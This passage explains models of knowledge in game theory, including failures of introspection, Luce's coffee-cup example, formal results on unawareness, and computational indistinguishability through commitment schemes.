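He gives a reason to expect negative introspection to fail before positive introspection does. Suppose that a person can know only statements up to some level of complexity, and that "I do not know p" is at least as complex as p. If p is too complex, she does not know p and cannot know that she does not know it. But "I know that I know p" may be no harder to grasp than "I know p", so positive introspection can still hold.

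### Keeping the partition for the householder

Defenders of the partition model can give the householder the cells {bark} and {silence} because, like the onlooker with poor eyesight, she could treat her own doubt as a signal. But the model then predicts the behaviour of an ideal reasoner. It predicts that the person with the two reports bets only at GG and gains 3/7 on average, when in fact she always bets and loses 1/7 on average.

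We can also keep her actual behaviour and change her prior. Let a state record both what she hears and whether there is an intruder.

| What she hears | Intruder? | Actual probability | Probability she acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barking | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Barking | No | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Yes | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Her cells are now "barking" and "nothing", which do not overlap. She behaves like someone who believes that the dog sleeps through half of all break-ins. Geanakoplos shows that the same construction works for every decision problem of this kind, and for games too. But we have to give up the common prior, on which Aumann's theorem depends, and the model does not explain why her prior is false. The model with overlapping sets does explain it, because there she acts as if she held the false prior when she fails to notice silence.

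### Four hundred and one cups of coffee

Transitivity fails when people can perceive large differences but not small ones. Hammond quotes a 1956 example from the psychologist Duncan Luce. We prepare 401 cups of coffee, numbered 0 to 400, and put 1 + i/100 cubes of sugar in cup i. A drinker cannot tell any cup from the next, but she can easily tell cup 0, with one cube, from cup 400, with five.

Suppose that she can distinguish any two cups except neighbours. Let E be the event that her cup contains at least two cubes, which is true of cups 100 to 400. To know E, she must rule out cup 99, which she cannot do if she has cup 100. She therefore knows E only with cups 101 to 400, and each further level of knowledge excludes one more cup.

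| Statement | Cups where it holds |
|---|---|
| The cup has at least two cubes | 100 to 400 |
| She knows this | 101 to 400 |
| She knows that she knows it | 102 to 400 |
| "She knows that" 300 times over | 400 |
| "She knows that" 301 times over | none |

At cup 101 she knows that there are at least two cubes, but she does not know that she knows it, because she cannot rule out cup 100, where she would not know it. Negative introspection also fails, because at cup 100 she does not know that there are at least two cubes but cannot rule out cup 101, where she would know it. With a coarser palate, the levels of knowledge (knowing, knowing that she knows, and so on) run out sooner. If she confuses cups up to 50 apart, only six levels hold even at cup 400. In the ring of deals, knowledge shrank in this way because each player had doubts about the other, but here one person's doubts are enough.

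The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge gained through imperfect senses always needs a margin for error. On his view, a person can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it.

Treating each set of possible cups as a signal does not help here, because no two cups have the same set. A drinker who reasoned from these sets would identify all 401 cups exactly, which nobody can do by taste.

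### Impressions and impossible states

Hammond restores the partition by making the drinker's impression part of the state, the remedy we used for a card seen in bad light. He supposes there are eleven impressions of sweetness, each covering a range one cube wide that overlaps the next by half a cube. Impression 3 covers cups with 1 to 2 cubes, impression 4 those with 1.5 to 2.5, and impression 5 those with 2 to 3. A cup with 1.9 cubes can produce impression 3 or 4, and a cup with 2.1 can produce 4 or 5, so she cannot tell them apart when both produce impression 4. A cup with one cube and a cup with five never produce the same impression.

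States in which she has the same impression again form a cell. If she has impression 5, she knows that there are at least two cubes, knows that she knows it, and so on.

However, the cup alone no longer determines whether she knows E. At 2.1 cubes, she knows E if her impression is 5 but not if it is 4. In a game, chance must choose the impression, so the modeller needs probabilities that Luce's example does not supply. The taster must also always be able to identify her own impression, as Hammond acknowledges. If neighbouring impressions are as hard to tell apart as neighbouring cups, the original problem returns. Williamson denies that people always have such access to their own states of mind.

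A further difficulty is that the drinker's perception can change. When she has a heavy cold, a cup with 2.7 cubes might give her impression 4, which is impossible when she is well. Hammond therefore keeps every pair of quantity and impression in the model and puts the pairs she currently knows to be impossible into one extra cell. Unlike states deleted by a public announcement, these pairs stay in the model and can become possible again.

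He stipulates that at an impossible state she would consider every state possible, on the principle that anything follows from a false premise. At a possible state, she considers only possible states. The relation therefore runs from impossible states to possible ones but not back, and negative introspection holds only for events made up of possible states. The modeller must also specify which states are impossible at each moment.

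### Possibilities that have not occurred to a player

Neither the six-state nor the twelve-state model of Kuhn poker can describe a player 1 who has never considered that player 2 might peek at his card. If he is *unaware* of the possibility, he does not know that she has peeked, and it would be odd to say that he knows that he does not know it. But if his uncertainty forms a partition, negative introspection holds, so he must know that he does not know it. Economists therefore hoped that models like the householder's could represent unawareness.

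*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) shows that these models cannot represent a player's unawareness of an event. The argument has four premises. In what follows, Ω is the set of all states and U(E) is the event that the player is unaware of E.

| Premise | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | A player unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it |
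| KU introspection | K U(E) = ∅ | A player never knows that they are unaware of a particular event |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | A player unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | A player always knows what is true at every state |

Together they imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K U(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The steps use AU introspection, plausibility, KU introspection and necessitation, in that order. In the third step, KU introspection implies that the player never knows U(E), so "the player does not know U(E)" holds at every state.

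The householder violates AU introspection. When the dog is silent, she seems unaware that it might have barked, so the event that she is unaware of this is {silence}. But the table above shows that at both states she knows that she does not know {silence}. By plausibility, she is therefore aware of {silence}, and so of her own unawareness.

Necessitation is the obvious premise to reject, because a player who has never thought of peeking can hardly know that player 2 has either peeked or not. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) shows that the knowledge of anyone who is genuinely unaware of something violates necessitation, and concludes that we cannot use this premise to refute the standard model. The paper replaces necessitation with a revised version that allows for unawareness.

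Suppose we give up necessitation but keep the other three premises and the rule that a player who knows an event also knows everything it implies. Every event implies Ω, so a player who does not know Ω knows nothing at all. To describe someone who is unaware of peeking but knows his own card, we must also drop that rule, and then sets of possible states no longer determine what he knows.

Dekel and colleagues also prove a result without necessitation or this rule. They assume instead that a player who is aware of a statement knows some trivial truth about it, such as that it implies itself. In a standard model, whether a player knows a statement depends only on the states where it is true, and every trivial truth holds at all states. So a player who is aware of any statement knows Ω. By the argument above, a player who is unaware of even one statement does not know Ω, and is therefore aware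 of none.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid both results by using several linked sets of states, some with richer descriptions than others. In the poker example, the poorer set contains the six deals. The richer set contains twelve states, each of which records a deal and whether player 2 has peeked, and is linked to that deal in the poorer set. Suppose the deal is QJ and player 2 has peeked. Player 1 considers two states possible, QJ and QK in the poorer set, where "player 2 has peeked" is neither true nor false.

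He therefore does not know that she has peeked, or that he does not know it, since both statements have a truth value only in the richer set. For the same reason he does not know the trivial truth "she has peeked or she has not", although he knows everything that holds throughout both sets. The trivial truth and what holds throughout both sets are now different events, so the proofs above no longer work. Player 2 considers states in the richer set possible, so she can know that he is unaware. Heifetz and colleagues report that their model satisfies all the requirements on unawareness proposed by then, along with strong properties of knowledge.

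The drawback is that the indistinguishability relation no longer links a state to itself, because Player 1 considers possible only a poorer description of the actual state. Some states exist only to describe how a player sees the situation, and Dekel and colleagues list the absence of such states among the assumptions that define a standard model. The modeller must also decide which descriptions each player has at each state. *Unawareness of Theorems* similarly uses several sets of states to model people who are unaware of a theorem but otherwise rational. This isolates one source of error without allowing false beliefs in general.

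### Information that takes too long to extract

Limits on computation, which make logical omniscience implausible in chess, can also create an information set. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) shows this with the envelope game, adding a move after E's answer in which A must open the envelope to have any chance of winning.

Players who communicate by computer can replace the envelope with a *commitment scheme*. A's program combines the choice with random digits and sends E a coded string. Later, A can reveal a key that proves what the choice was. Each string fits only one choice, so A cannot change the choice after sending the string. With unlimited time, E could work out the choice from the string. Formally, she sees a different string for each choice, so her cells are single histories and the game has perfect information. But if she is limited to efficient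 programs, she does no better than if A had used an envelope.

Two random sources of strings are *computationally indistinguishable* when every efficient program responds to them in almost the same way. More precisely, for strings of length n, take any program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The difference between its probabilities of answering "yes" on the two sources must fall below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k as n grows.

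The definition applies to a sequence of games with longer and longer strings. Halpern and colleagues specify when such a sequence represents a single abstract game. They then prove that if two histories share an information set in the abstract game, the strings that stand for them are computationally indistinguishable when players use the corresponding strategies. If an efficient program could tell the strings apart, a player could use it to choose a different action for each history, and the sequence would not represent the abstract game, which allows only uniform strategies. They also show that every equilibrium of the abstract game corresponds to an equilibrium of the sequence, in which no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient program.

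We can therefore analyse the simple game with an envelope and ignore the cryptographic details. But the result depends on secure commitment schemes, which cryptographers assume exist but have not proved to exist. E's ignorance also depends on A's behaviour, since E may be able to work out A's choice if A picks the "random" digits carelessly. By contrast, the information sets of an ordinary game do not depend on anyone's strategy.

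The relation holds between random sources, not between individual strings, since for any one string some program happens to print the right answer. It is an equivalence relation because the sum of two differences that shrink this fast also shrinks this fast. But this holds only as n grows without limit. If n is fixed and we call two sources alike when no program of a given size separates them by more than, say, one in a thousand, then a chain of small differences can add up to a large one, as with the cups of coffee.
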